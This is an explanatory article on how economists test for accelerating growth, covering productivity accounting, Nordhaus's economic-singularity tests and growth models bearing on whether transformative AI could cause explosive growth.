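# Statistical Tests for Accelerating Economic Growth and What They Say About Transformative AI

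## Growth, productivity and what counts as an acceleration

Tests for accelerating economic growth check statistically whether an economy's long-run growth rate is rising. Economists have long used such methods to date slowdowns and revivals in productivity. More recently, some have used the same data to study whether information technology, and especially artificial intelligence, is beginning to change the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. The best-known tests are in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017). He borrowed the idea of a "singularity", a point after which machines improve faster and faster, from computer science and worked out which national statistics should change if one were near. Other economists look for breaks in the average rate of productivity growth, fit curves to estimates of output over thousands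 of years, or infer investors' expectations from interest rates. Most of the data are American, and results for the United States may not hold for countries that are still catching up with richer ones.

### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people work with more skill or better methods, and also when their employer buys them more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to exclude the effect of added machines. Its growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured labor and capital does not explain. Older publications call TFP multifactor productivity.

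The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official American figures for both. Its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* sets out the method, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Robert Solow. The method rests on one identity:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labor share × labor growth) + TFP growth

The capital and labor shares are shares of income, so if the owners of capital receive 38 cents of every dollar the economy earns, the capital share is 0.38 and the labor share is 0.62. Statisticians can observe every term except TFP growth, so they find it by subtraction.

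BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) provides an example in its 2025 figures for private nonfarm business, which excludes farms, government, households and nonprofit institutions. Output grew 2.6 percent, capital 2.7 percent and labor 1.1 percent. The two inputs combined grew 1.7 percent, which implies a capital share of about 0.38. Capital therefore contributed 0.38 × 2.7, or 1.0 percentage point, and labor 0.62 × 1.1, or 0.7 points. That leaves 0.9 points for TFP, compared with the 0.8 that BLS calculates from unrounded numbers.

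Rearranging the identity shows where labor productivity comes from:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital share × growth of capital per hour) + (labor share × growth of labor composition)

The middle term is capital deepening. Labor composition is an index of the workforce's age, education and sex, which BLS uses to weight hours of better-paid work more heavily. Labor productivity grew 2.2 percent in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8 points, capital deepening 0.9 and labor composition 0.4, which sum to 2.1 because of rounding. In 2024 productivity grew 3.0 percent, and most of the difference came from TFP, which contributed 1.5 points that year.

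Labor productivity can rise even when TFP does not. Suppose companies spend heavily on data centers for two years and then stop. Labor productivity rises while the spending lasts because each hour of work has more capital behind it, even if the economy gets no better at turning inputs into output. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, warns that a temporary surge like this can mislead anyone who uses labor productivity as a guide to the long run. TFP is the better guide, but it is a residual, so it includes whatever statisticians fail to measure. BLS lists technology, economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between firms among the sources of TFP growth.

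The identity also requires the percentage by which output would rise if capital alone rose by 1 percent, which nobody observes. Income shares can be used instead under two assumptions: markets are perfectly competitive, so each input earns what it adds to output, and doubling all inputs doubles output. Where firms have market power, part of what counts as capital income is pure profit. The capital share is then too high as a weight, and since capital usually grows faster than labor, the calculation attributes too much growth to inputs and too little to TFP.

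### Level, growth rate, and rising growth

A prediction that a technology will "boost growth" can mean one of three things. The technology may raise the level of output once, making the economy richer than it would have been, after which growth returns to its old rate. It may raise the growth rate permanently. Or it may cause the growth rate itself to keep rising.

The table shows an economy that starts with an output of 100 and has been growing at 2 percent a year. In the level case, growth rises to 3 percent for the five years in which firms adopt the technology, then returns to 2 percent. In the growth case, it stays at 3 percent. In the last row, the growth rate starts from 2 percent and increases by 15 percent each year (to 2.3 percent, then 2.6, then 3.0, and so on).

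| Path | Output, year 5 | Output, year 10 | Output, year 20 | Growth in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 110 | 122 | 149 | 2% |
| One-time rise in level | 116 | 128 | 156 | 2% |
| Lasting rise in growth rate | 116 | 134 | 181 | 3% |
| Growth rate keeps rising | 116 | 158 | 872 | 33% |

After five years, a level effect and a growth effect have produced identical data. No statistical method can tell them apart yet, because they differ only in what happens later. Real adoption is less tidy, which makes the problem worse. A technology that takes twenty years to spread, and adds a percentage point to annual growth while it does, will look like a permanent change in the growth rate until it has finished spreading.

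Rising growth may be harder to spot in real data than in the table. On the table's rising-growth path, the growth rate reaches 4 percent by year 5, which would be visible in data with little year-to-year variation, and passes 20 percent by year 17. But the 15 percent annual increase in the growth rate was an arbitrary choice. If the growth rate instead rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, output in year 20 is 182, compared with 181 for an economy growing at a steady 3 percent, so a slow acceleration can be hard to distinguish from constant growth even after two decades.

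Which of these a technology produces depends on how it affects further invention. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, illustrate this with three older inventions. The light bulb made nearly all indoor work safer and easier. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it, and the extra growth stopped once they all had it. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it led to other inventions. Factories no longer had to arrange their machines around belts driven from a central engine, and the new layouts brought further gains, so the dynamo produced a series of overlapping temporary boosts. The compound microscope made research itself more productive, and Baily and colleagues credit inventions of that type with a sustained increase in growth. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They consider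 this encouraging but not conclusive, because the effect on growth also depends on how fast firms adopt the technology, and firms were slow to adopt earlier technologies of this importance.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes an economy in which machines no longer need human labor to produce more output, including more machines. Such an economy grows at a fast but constant rate if the machines stay as good as they are, and at a rising rate if they keep improving.

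### Trend and cycle

Actual productivity data are less smooth than the paths in the table. Economists separate the trend, the average rate over a decade or more, from the cycle, the swings that come with recessions and recoveries. In the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, US TFP grew 3.9 percent in 2021, fell 1.1 percent in 2022 and grew 1.6 percent in 2023. The jump in 2021 and the drop in 2022 do not reflect similar changes in American technology.

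Several mechanisms produce such swings. When orders fall, a firm that expects them to return may keep its trained staff, so output per hour drops even though the workers are as skilled as before. Other firms cut hours quickly. Hours vary more than capital in the short run, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes*, so a wave of layoffs leaves more equipment for each remaining hour of work and can raise labor productivity during a slump. BLS estimates capital input from the stock of machines, buildings and software, so an idle machine counts about as much as a busy one. Measured TFP therefore falls when factories go idle and rises when they start up again.

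Changes in the mix of workers can also raise measured productivity. Suppose a firm has two employees, one producing $60 of output an hour and the other $20, for an average of $40. If the firm lays off the second employee, the average rises 50 percent to $60, though neither worker has become more productive. Something like this happened across the United States in 2020. Younger and less-educated workers are more likely to lose their jobs in a recession, and BLS's index of labor composition, which normally grows about 0.5 percent a year, rose 2.8 percent. With a labor share of about 0.62, that alone would have added some 1.7 points to labor productivity growth. AP's *US productivity increases 4.9% in third quarter* (2020) reported that productivity had surged at an annual rate of 10.6 percent in the second quarter, in the depths of the pandemic. The composition index fell 0.8 percent the next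 year as businesses reopened.

Quarterly figures need care because BLS reports them as annual rates, which show what a year's growth would be if the quarter's pace continued. The latest release put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output per hour rose about 0.9 percent during the quarter itself and 2.1 percent over the year. Revisions can be as large as the change a test is meant to detect. BLS first reported growth of 1.4 percent for the second quarter of 2026, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and revised it to 2.1 percent three months later. Early in 2026, BLS lowered its figures for hours worked in six consecutive quarters without changing those for output, which helped raise average growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. When an earlier quarter came in at 4.9 percent, The Productivity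 Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* said the number suggested an improving trend, but added that "one quarter does not a trend make".

The usual remedy is to average over complete business cycles, so that each period includes both good and bad years. Measured this way, US labor productivity grew 2.2 percent a year in 1990–2000, 2.7 percent in 2000–07, 1.5 percent in 2007–19 and 2.2 percent in 2019–25, a cycle that is still in progress. Because a cycle can last ten years or more, a change in trend that began last year will hardly show in the average.

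### How large a change would count

Aghion, Jones and Jones describe growth rates as constant over most of the twentieth century, which provides a baseline for judging an acceleration. US labor productivity grew 2.0 percent a year on average between 1987 and 2025, and TFP grew 0.9 percent. A lasting extra percentage point would raise labor productivity growth to 3 percent, above the average of any business cycle since 1990, and output per hour would double in 23 years instead of 35. The US last sustained growth close to 3 percent for decades during the boom after the Second World War. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 points a year through 2040, so an extra point would be a historic change but still falls within the range of fairly ordinary forecasts, toward the upper end.

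Explosive growth means output growth far above anything on record and still rising. Nordhaus quantifies this by dating the economic singularity to the time when growth crosses 20 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles in less than four years. A lasting increase of one percentage point would take an economy growing at 2 percent one eighteenth of the way to that threshold.

Transformative AI falls somewhere between, depending on the definition. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the term for a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, in a vastly shorter time. This is the usual definition, and it doesn't specify a growth rate. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. For the United States, where the average is 0.9 percent, this means 2.7 to 4.5 percent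 a year. Labor productivity would grow faster, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. In the standard growth model, capital per hour eventually grows as fast as output per hour, so labor productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by the labor share, or roughly 4 to 7 percent. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, mentions a less demanding use of the word, in a 2016 report by the consulting firm Accenture that called a doubling of growth rates in developed countries "transformative".

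Researchers who find no acceleration therefore have to state the threshold they used. An economy whose labor productivity grew 6 percent a year would fall far short of Nordhaus's 20 percent test but would meet the definition that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use. A lasting rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent a year would be historic but would meet neither standard.

Some definitions of transformative AI don't mention growth. In their introduction to a conference volume, the same three economists describe the technology as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). They take this to mean millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. Such AI could exist for some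 time before it affected productivity figures. In one of the volume's chapters, the geniuses are underused at first because managers have designed their workflows to avoid problems that need a genius and are slow to change them.

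## What growth models predict as explosive growth approaches

A test that requires 20 percent growth would detect an explosion only after it had begun. To find earlier signals, economists use growth models to predict how other statistics, such as capital's share of income or the interest rate, will change while growth is still ordinary. The models all predict that output growth rises, but their predictions differ on several other signals, in some cases about whether the statistic rises or falls.

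### The supply-side model

Nordhaus starts from the cost of computing, which fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. That decline need not speed up the whole economy, because production also takes labor, energy and materials. In his account, whether it does depends on how easily firms can use information in place of these other inputs.

The 2017 draft of his article, which Nordhaus published in a journal in 2021, has a model with two inputs. One is information capital, K, whose productivity, A, grows at a fast and constant rate h. He lumps everything else together as labor, L, which grows slowly at rate n. Two equations describe the economy:

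Y = F(AK, L)

yearly change in K = sY − δK

Here Y is output, s is the fraction of output that people save and invest, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Dividing the second equation by K shows that the capital stock grows at sY/K − δ. Output growth is then a weighted average of the growth of effective capital (AK) and the growth of labor:

growth of Y = β(h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − β)n

With competitive markets, the weight β equals capital's share of income. Because A keeps growing faster than labor, effective capital becomes more plentiful relative to workers. Future growth depends on how β responds, and that response depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between effective capital and labor.

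If σ is below one, machines are a poor replacement for people. Effective capital becomes abundant, but its price falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks. β tends to zero, output growth tends to n, and output per worker stops growing no matter how good computers become.

If σ equals one, price and quantity changes cancel, so the capital share β stays constant and growth settles at n + βh/(1 − β). With β at 35 percent, h at 10 percent and no labor growth (n = 0), growth is 5.4 percent a year indefinitely.

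If σ is above one, firms shift toward the improving input strongly enough that its income share rises. β tends to one and labor drops out of the equation. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, where c is a constant, so output per unit of capital, Y/K, equals cA and rises at rate h. Growth tends to

h + sY/K − δ

and it keeps rising because Y/K does. Suppose people save a fifth of output and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. The term sY/K is then 10 percent. With h at 10 percent, Y/K doubles in seven years, which takes the term to 20 percent, and seven years after that it is 40 percent. Better machines produce more output, a fixed fraction of the output becomes new machines, and those machines are better still.

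The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this result even though the rate of innovation never changes. All the acceleration comes from the economy's shift toward the input that was already improving fast. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output stays finite at every date.

Any elasticity above one is sufficient because A improves steadily. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers growth from capital accumulation alone, without technological progress, and notes that the required elasticity may then be somewhat higher than one, depending on the model's other parameters. If A is constant, output per unit of capital falls toward a floor as capital accumulates, and growth can continue only if the saving from that output exceeds depreciation. If A keeps growing, the floor eventually rises enough for saving to exceed depreciation.

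The result surprised Nordhaus, so he checked it with a simulation. He held labor constant, let A grow 10 percent a year and set σ at 1.25. For decades, the capital share rises slowly and growth increases gradually. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200 percent a year, the top of the chart's scale. Slower improvement in capital produces the same pattern much later.

### How quickly the capital share would rise

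The long delay comes from the arithmetic of income shares, which is easiest to follow with odds. These are capital's share divided by labor's, so a capital share of 35 percent means odds of 35/65, or 0.54. A share of 80 percent means odds of 4. In the standard production function with a constant elasticity, the odds grow at a rate of

(σ − 1)/σ × growth of effective capital per worker

If A grows 10 percent a year and the capital stock grows 2 percent while labor stays constant, effective capital per worker grows 12 percent a year. With σ at 1.25, the multiplier is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so the odds grow 2.4 percent a year. Rising 7.4-fold, from 0.54 to 4, then takes about 84 years with continuous compounding. With σ at 2, the multiplier is 0.5, the odds grow 6 percent a year, and the same increase takes about 33 years.

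Growth in the simulation passes 20 percent a year when the share reaches about 80 percent, so the table shows how long it takes to get there from two starting points. The 35 percent start treats all capital as if it improved like computers. The 5 percent start illustrates the case where only a small part of the economy's capital does.

| Elasticity (σ) | Yearly growth of the odds | Years from 35% to 80% | Years from 5% to 80% |
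|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −3.0% | never | never |
| 1.05 | 0.6% | 351 | 758 |
| 1.25 | 2.4% | 84 | 180 |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | 50 | 108 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 33 | 72 |

Growth eventually explodes in an economy with an elasticity of 1.05 but not in one with an elasticity of 0.95, yet the two economies would look much alike for a century. Economists need to know whether the elasticity is above one to tell whether an explosion is coming. To tell whether it is coming within a lifetime, they also need to know how far above one the elasticity is, which is harder to estimate.

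The figures in the table are based on effective capital growing at a constant 12 percent a year. In the full model, its growth speeds up as saving rises with output, so the capital share reaches 80 percent sooner than in the table, though the first decade would differ little. With σ at 1.25, the capital share would rise from 35 to just under 41 percent in ten years. This rise would be clear, but other causes, such as rising monopoly profits, could also produce it.

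### Demand for goods that get cheaper

Growth could also accelerate because of what people buy. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that some industries, such as manufacturing, raise their productivity quickly, while others, such as the performing arts, hardly can. The slow industries become relatively expensive, and if people keep buying their services, they take up a growing share of spending and pull average growth down. This effect is known as Baumol's cost disease. In the reverse case, which Nordhaus calls "cost euphoria," people respond to falling prices by spending a larger share of their money on the fast-improving goods, and average growth rises.

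He works this out for two goods, information and handicrafts, whose productivity grows at rates h₁ and h₂. The growth of total consumption is the average of h₁ and h₂, weighted by spending shares. The ratio of the two shares changes each year by

(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

where σ now measures how readily consumers switch between the two goods. Computers provide his example. Their price had been falling about 10 percent a year relative to other goods, and they made up about 2.0 percent of consumption in 2000. With an elasticity of 1.25 their share would grow 2.5 percent a year and reach 2.6 percent after a decade. The extra 0.6 points of spending on a good that improves 10 percent a year adds 0.06 points to the growth of consumption. With an elasticity of 0.75 the share would shrink instead.

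Demand alone cannot cause explosive growth. Even if consumers eventually spent everything on information, consumption would grow only as fast as information improves, a constant 10 percent a year in the example. Consumer goods do not produce more goods, so the demand-side model lacks the feedback from output to capital that drives growth in the supply-side model.

### Research that feeds on its own results

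In the supply-side model technology improves at a fixed rate. A different family of models, which goes back to work by Paul Romer in 1986 and 1990, treats knowledge as something an economy produces. Nordhaus gives a simplified version. Let output be AL, where A is now the stock of knowledge, and let a fraction λ of output go into research. If research spending R yields new knowledge at a rate of R to the power b, then

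growth of A = λᵇ × Lᵇ × Aᵇ⁻¹

When b is below one, each addition to knowledge makes the next percentage gain harder, and growth fades unless the labor force keeps expanding. When b equals one and the labor force is constant, growth is constant too. When b is above one, each discovery raises the growth rate of knowledge.

The last case leads to infinite output at a finite date, unlike the supply-side model. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) applies the same mathematics to AI systems that design their successors. He assumes A increases at a rate proportional to A to the power n. If n is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite after a time equal to one divided by its initial growth rate. An economy that starts at 2 percent growth would then reach infinite output in 50 years.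 If n is 1.1, it would take 500 years, and if n is 1, it would never happen. Kendiukhov treats infinity as a stand-in for a change of regime, since physical limits would intervene first.

He also identifies a difficulty in estimating n. Any observed growth rate is compatible with any value of n, because some constant of proportionality will always make the equation fit. An economy heading for an explosion can therefore have the same growth rate today as one heading for steady growth. To estimate n, one needs a change in the growth rate, which appears as an upward bend from a straight line when the data are plotted on a logarithmic scale.

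Economists have mostly set the explosive version aside. Nordhaus, drawing on 1995 papers by Charles Jones, explains that it relies on the unattractive assumption that research has no diminishing returns, and that productivity growth has not accelerated as the theory requires. AI has revived interest in the explosive version because it could remove a limit on research. The number of human researchers depends on population, but an economy that can manufacture researchers can use the proceeds of past research to build more of them, which could offset diminishing returns. The conditions for explosive growth remain strict even when AI research is automated, according to a recent analysis by Davidson, as described in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026).

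In the simplified model of research feedback, output uses no capital, so growth can explode without a rise in the capital share. An economist could therefore count a flat capital share as evidence against the supply-side model, but not against this one.

### Tasks that stay hard to automate

The main argument against both routes is that production consists of many tasks, and the ones machines cannot do will hold back the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones reach this argument from an older model by Joseph Zeira without this obstacle. In Zeira's model, long-run growth of output per worker equals g/(1 − α), where g is the growth of general technology and α is both the importance of the automated tasks and the capital share. With g at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent when α is one third, 3 percent when it is two thirds and 10 percent when it is 0.9.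 But people have been automating work for 200 years, and over most of the twentieth century neither growth nor the capital share rose as the formula implies.

Aghion and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so a surplus of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, but accumulating capital lowers it, because automated tasks become cheaper and people do not buy enough more of them to offset the lower price. In one example, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. Almost everything is eventually automated, yet growth stays steady, the capital share levels off at around one third, and labor still earns about two thirds of income from a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero. The same reasoning applies to research. If some steps in making a discovery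 still need people, automating the other steps need not cause explosive growth.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines can suddenly do an infinite amount of some tasks while the quantity of the others is unchanged. If the automated tasks accounted for 2 percent of costs, output rises by only 2 percent. If they accounted for half of costs, output doubles, and at 90 percent it rises tenfold. This limit on output disappears only when no tasks are left for people. Nordhaus illustrates this last step with an aircraft's crew. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

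Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the argument with US data. In their model, capital and labor are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. Better machines raised productivity mostly because firms kept automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950.

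When Jones and Tonetti run the model forward, growth accelerates because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. They label the paper preliminary, and its history of automation relies on what they call a heroic measurement, in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each year. In a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

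Growth can explode even with weak links. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which production generates data, and data both improves machines at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones. Once capital can accumulate, growth explodes in finite time even if tasks are strong complements and additional data yields steeply diminishing returns. In the example by Aghion and colleagues, by contrast, a machine that takes over a task never gets better at it. Whether bottlenecks prevent an explosion therefore depends on how fast the remaining human tasks disappear and how fast machines improve at the tasks they have already taken over. Farboodi and colleagues stress that capital and labor need not be gross substitutes (have an elasticity of substitution above one) at any point along the way. An estimated elasticity below one is thus weaker evidence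 against an explosion than the supply-side model implies, because it describes the economy under today's division of tasks, which automation changes.

### Interest rates and the capital-output ratio

Economists who share much of the same theory have published opposite predictions about two signals, one of which is the return on capital. In his 2017 draft, Nordhaus states that as growth accelerates, the return on capital and real interest rates "fall to zero". But his own equation, Y = cAK, implies that the return rises, because one more unit of capital adds cA to output and A grows without limit. Heavy saving cannot push the return down, because output is proportional to capital, with no diminishing returns.

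The return on capital falls to zero when σ is below one. In that case Y/K settles at a constant while capital's share of output vanishes, so the return, which is the product of the two, also vanishes. Nordhaus introduces his claim with a passage from John Maynard Keynes about capital becoming so abundant that it earns almost nothing, and he notes that Keynes's outcome requires an elasticity below one. He gives no separate reason for expecting falling returns when the elasticity is above one. An appendix to the draft sets out a weaker rule from the economist Herbert Simon. An innovation lowers costs at existing wages and interest rates, so competition must raise wages, interest rates or both. Under this rule, the interest rate can fall only if wages rise enough to compensate.

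The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects interest rates to rise, partly because capital becomes more productive and partly because people who expect to be much richer see less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) base a forecasting method on the saving argument. The supply-side model leaves that argument out, because it assumes people save the same fraction of output whatever they expect. The equations support the Stanford prediction for an economy approaching explosive growth.

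The other disputed signal is the capital-output ratio. Nordhaus expects it to rise at an accelerating pace. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects it to fall eventually because each unit of capital would produce more and more output, though certain kinds of capital might multiply before automation is extensive enough to raise output much. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring capital differently. Nordhaus measures it in efficiency units, so his ratio is AK/Y, while the Stanford team uses K/Y, which leaves out that adjustment.

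The supply-side model produces both movements. While labor still matters, effective capital grows faster than output, so AK/Y rises. For the capital share to rise from 35 to 80 percent, AK/Y must increase about 62-fold if σ is 1.25 and about fivefold if σ is 2. Once output is proportional to effective capital, AK/Y stays constant at 1/c, while K/Y falls at rate h. An accelerating rise in AK/Y can therefore signal that explosive growth is approaching, but it is not a permanent feature of explosive growth. Published capital figures lie somewhere between K and AK, because statistical agencies correct for quality only as well as they can measure it. Theory does not predict whether such a mixture should rise or fall relative to output.

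### Which signals the models share

The table compares the supply-side model, with an elasticity above one, to the alternatives.

| Signal | Supply-side model | Other models or claims |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output and labor productivity | Rises without limit | Also rises in every other model of explosive growth, but late where weak links persist |
| TFP growth | Rises toward h | Rises without limit if research feeds on itself |
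| Capital share | Rises toward 100% | Can stay near one third while tasks are complements; need not move if research drives growth |
| Interest rates | Rise | Fall, in the text of Nordhaus's draft |
| Effective capital per unit of output (AK/Y) | Rises, then levels off | No common prediction |
| Capital per unit of output (K/Y) | Falls in the end | May rise first, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
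| Wages | Rise ever faster | Stagnate in the long run, according to Farboodi and colleagues |
| Elasticity between capital and labor | Must be above one | May be below one along the way |

Output growth and labor productivity growth are the only measures that rise in all the models that end in an explosion. TFP is less reliable for detecting an approaching explosion than for distinguishing a lasting improvement from an investment boom. If statisticians ignore the quality of machines, TFP growth in the supply-side model equals the capital share times h. If h is 10 percent, TFP growth can never exceed 10 percent, even when output is doubling every few months, and the rest of the acceleration appears as capital deepening. Nordhaus explains that if statisticians measure quality correctly, rapid TFP growth appears in the industries that make information technology, while an airline that buys the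 equipment shows rapid growth of inputs and output but ordinary TFP growth.

Wages depend on how easily machines can replace workers. In the supply-side model, wages grow at the rate of output per worker divided by σ, so with σ at 1.25 they grow four fifths as fast as output per worker. In the simulation, wage growth reaches 200 percent a year by year 80, although labor's share of income is close to zero by then. If machines can perfectly replace some workers, however, those workers' wages fall with the price of capital. Nordhaus compares them to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who were prized for adding columns of figures quickly until adding machines replaced them. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, wages rise at first and then stagnate, because the gain from better machines and the loss of tasks to them eventually cancel out. Neither fast-rising nor stagnant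 wages would therefore be enough to show whether explosive growth was coming.

AI's share of income has a similar problem. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares a future in which AI remains a tool with one in which it can replace human cognitive work entirely. AI's share can rise and later fall in both, so an early surge is consistent with either. In the first future, the share falls because human thinking becomes the scarce input, and workers earn the income AI loses. In the second, physical capital such as computing hardware and robots becomes scarce, so that income goes to its owners instead.

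## Nordhaus's tests and their results after 2000

Nordhaus compared the supply-side model's predictions with US data in a 2015 draft, a 2017 revision and a 2021 article. He concluded each time that the singularity is not near. The list of tests changed between versions, so accounts of his work give different scores. The 2015 draft has seven tests, one on consumer demand and six on production, and two of the seven are positive. The 2017 revision has six, all on production. Two are weakly positive, three are negative and one is ambiguous.

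| Sign of an approaching singularity | 2015 draft | 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Positive |
| Capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Negative | Dropped |
| Wages grow ever faster | Negative | Dropped |
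| Consumers spend a growing share on fast-improving goods | Negative | Negative, but outside the count |
| Elasticity between capital and labor is above one | Not on the list | Ambiguous |
| TFP growth rises outside the IT industries, a clue to mismeasured technology | Not on the list | Negative |

The four tests that appear in both versions gave the same results in both, so the score changed because the list of tests changed, not because of new evidence. The two tests that Nordhaus dropped had failed clearly. The price of private capital relative to wages fell 1.4 percent a year in 1960–90, 1.5 percent in the 1990s and only 0.5 percent in 2000–12. Real pay in private business grew 2.3 percent a year in 1960–90, 2.6 percent in the 1990s and 1.5 percent in 2000–13.

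The published article keeps the six tests of the 2017 revision, judging by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's list of its indicators. In the introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, Nordhaus calls his conclusion "tentative" and says the tests can give early warning. All of the article's results predate generative AI. In Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the TFP file dates from September 2019 but the capital-stock file dates from June 2014, which suggests that the article's capital-stock results still end around 2012.

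*Failed Singularity Model* treats four wrong signs out of six as a rejection of the model. Nordhaus intended the tests for a more modest purpose, to track whether the economy is stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating. Counting passes and failures also ignores how reliable each test is. The two tests that passed use the capital share and the information-capital share. Nordhaus pointed out in the 2015 draft that these are ratios of current-dollar values, so errors in price indexes hardly affect them. The productivity and wage tests, which failed, depend on how well statisticians separate price increases from improvements in quality.

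### The elasticity of substitution

The supply-side model leads to explosive growth only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one. Nordhaus estimated it from BLS data on private business for 1948–2014, using the relation

log(capital share ÷ labor share) = constant + (σ − 1)/σ × log(capital ÷ labor)

Capital per worker rose for most of that time, so capital's share of income should have risen if σ is above one and fallen if σ is below one. But technology may also have been shifting income toward capital or labor. Nordhaus allowed for a steady shift by adding a time trend to some of the regressions, which changed the result.

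| Period | σ without a trend | σ with a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–65 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

An error in one year's data tends to persist into the next, which makes such estimates look more precise than they are. When Nordhaus corrected for this, the two estimates for the whole period became 1.12 and 0.75, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.13. Neither differs from one at the usual significance level. He rated the test ambiguous because neither his estimates nor earlier studies reliably show whether the elasticity is above or below one.

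The lower figures are arguably better. Leaving out the trend assumes that technology favors neither input, whereas in the model being tested all technical progress improves capital. A regression consistent with the model would include the trend, unless official capital figures already capture every improvement in quality, and with a trend every estimate is below one. Even the higher figures would not imply a fast explosion. If effective capital per worker grows 12 percent a year, as the previous section assumed, capital's share would take about 237 years to rise from 35 to 80 percent with an elasticity of 1.08, and about 105 years with an elasticity of 1.19.

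Other economists' estimates also fall above and below one. Nordhaus cites work by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues from 1961 that mostly found values below one, a 1976 study by Ernst Berndt with values clustering around 1.2, and a 2008 survey by Robert Chirinko that put the weight of evidence below one. Two papers from 2014 show how much the method matters. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25 in their study of the falling labor share around the world, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval used data on individual plants to estimate 0.7 for US manufacturing.

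*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) describes most estimates of the elasticity as well below one. It responds to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who argue that AI will let capital take nearly all income. They accept that substituting capital for labor has been hard in the past but expect it to become easy once robots can do enough of what workers do, and Albrecht finds that plausible. If they are right, an estimate from 1948–2014 describes an economy that AI would replace, so a low value offers limited reassurance. Economists would have to re-estimate the elasticity as the technology spreads, but the regressions above need decades of data to produce even an ambiguous answer.

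Nordhaus also looked at information capital alone by comparing changes in each asset's share of the capital stock with changes in its relative price. If an asset's share of the total value rises even as it gets cheaper, substitution is elastic (above 1). Over 1929–2015, the estimated elasticity is 1.6 for information-processing equipment and 3.5 for intellectual property, which includes software and research and development (R&D). For 2000–15 alone, it is 0.7 for information-processing equipment, 0.6 for computers, 1.25 for software and 1.9 for R&D. By this measure, computers, whose progress inspired the singularity hypothesis, had become a poor substitute for other capital.

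The method is fragile, however. It treats every change in an asset's share as an effect of its price, including changes caused by firms finding new uses for the asset. When the relative price barely changes, the calculation divides by a number close to zero, which produces an elasticity of 387 for R&D in 1989–2000.

### Productivity and the capital-output ratio

The productivity test has the simplest criterion, which is that productivity growth should be rising. Nordhaus combined BLS data with estimates by the economic historian Robert Gordon to track TFP growth by decade back to 1890. Growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and then fell, and it averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14. In a more formal comparison in the 2015 draft, average growth was 0.03 percentage points lower in 1990–2012 than in earlier years, with a margin of error of the same size. The BLS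 average for 1987–2025 is no higher, at 0.9 percent.

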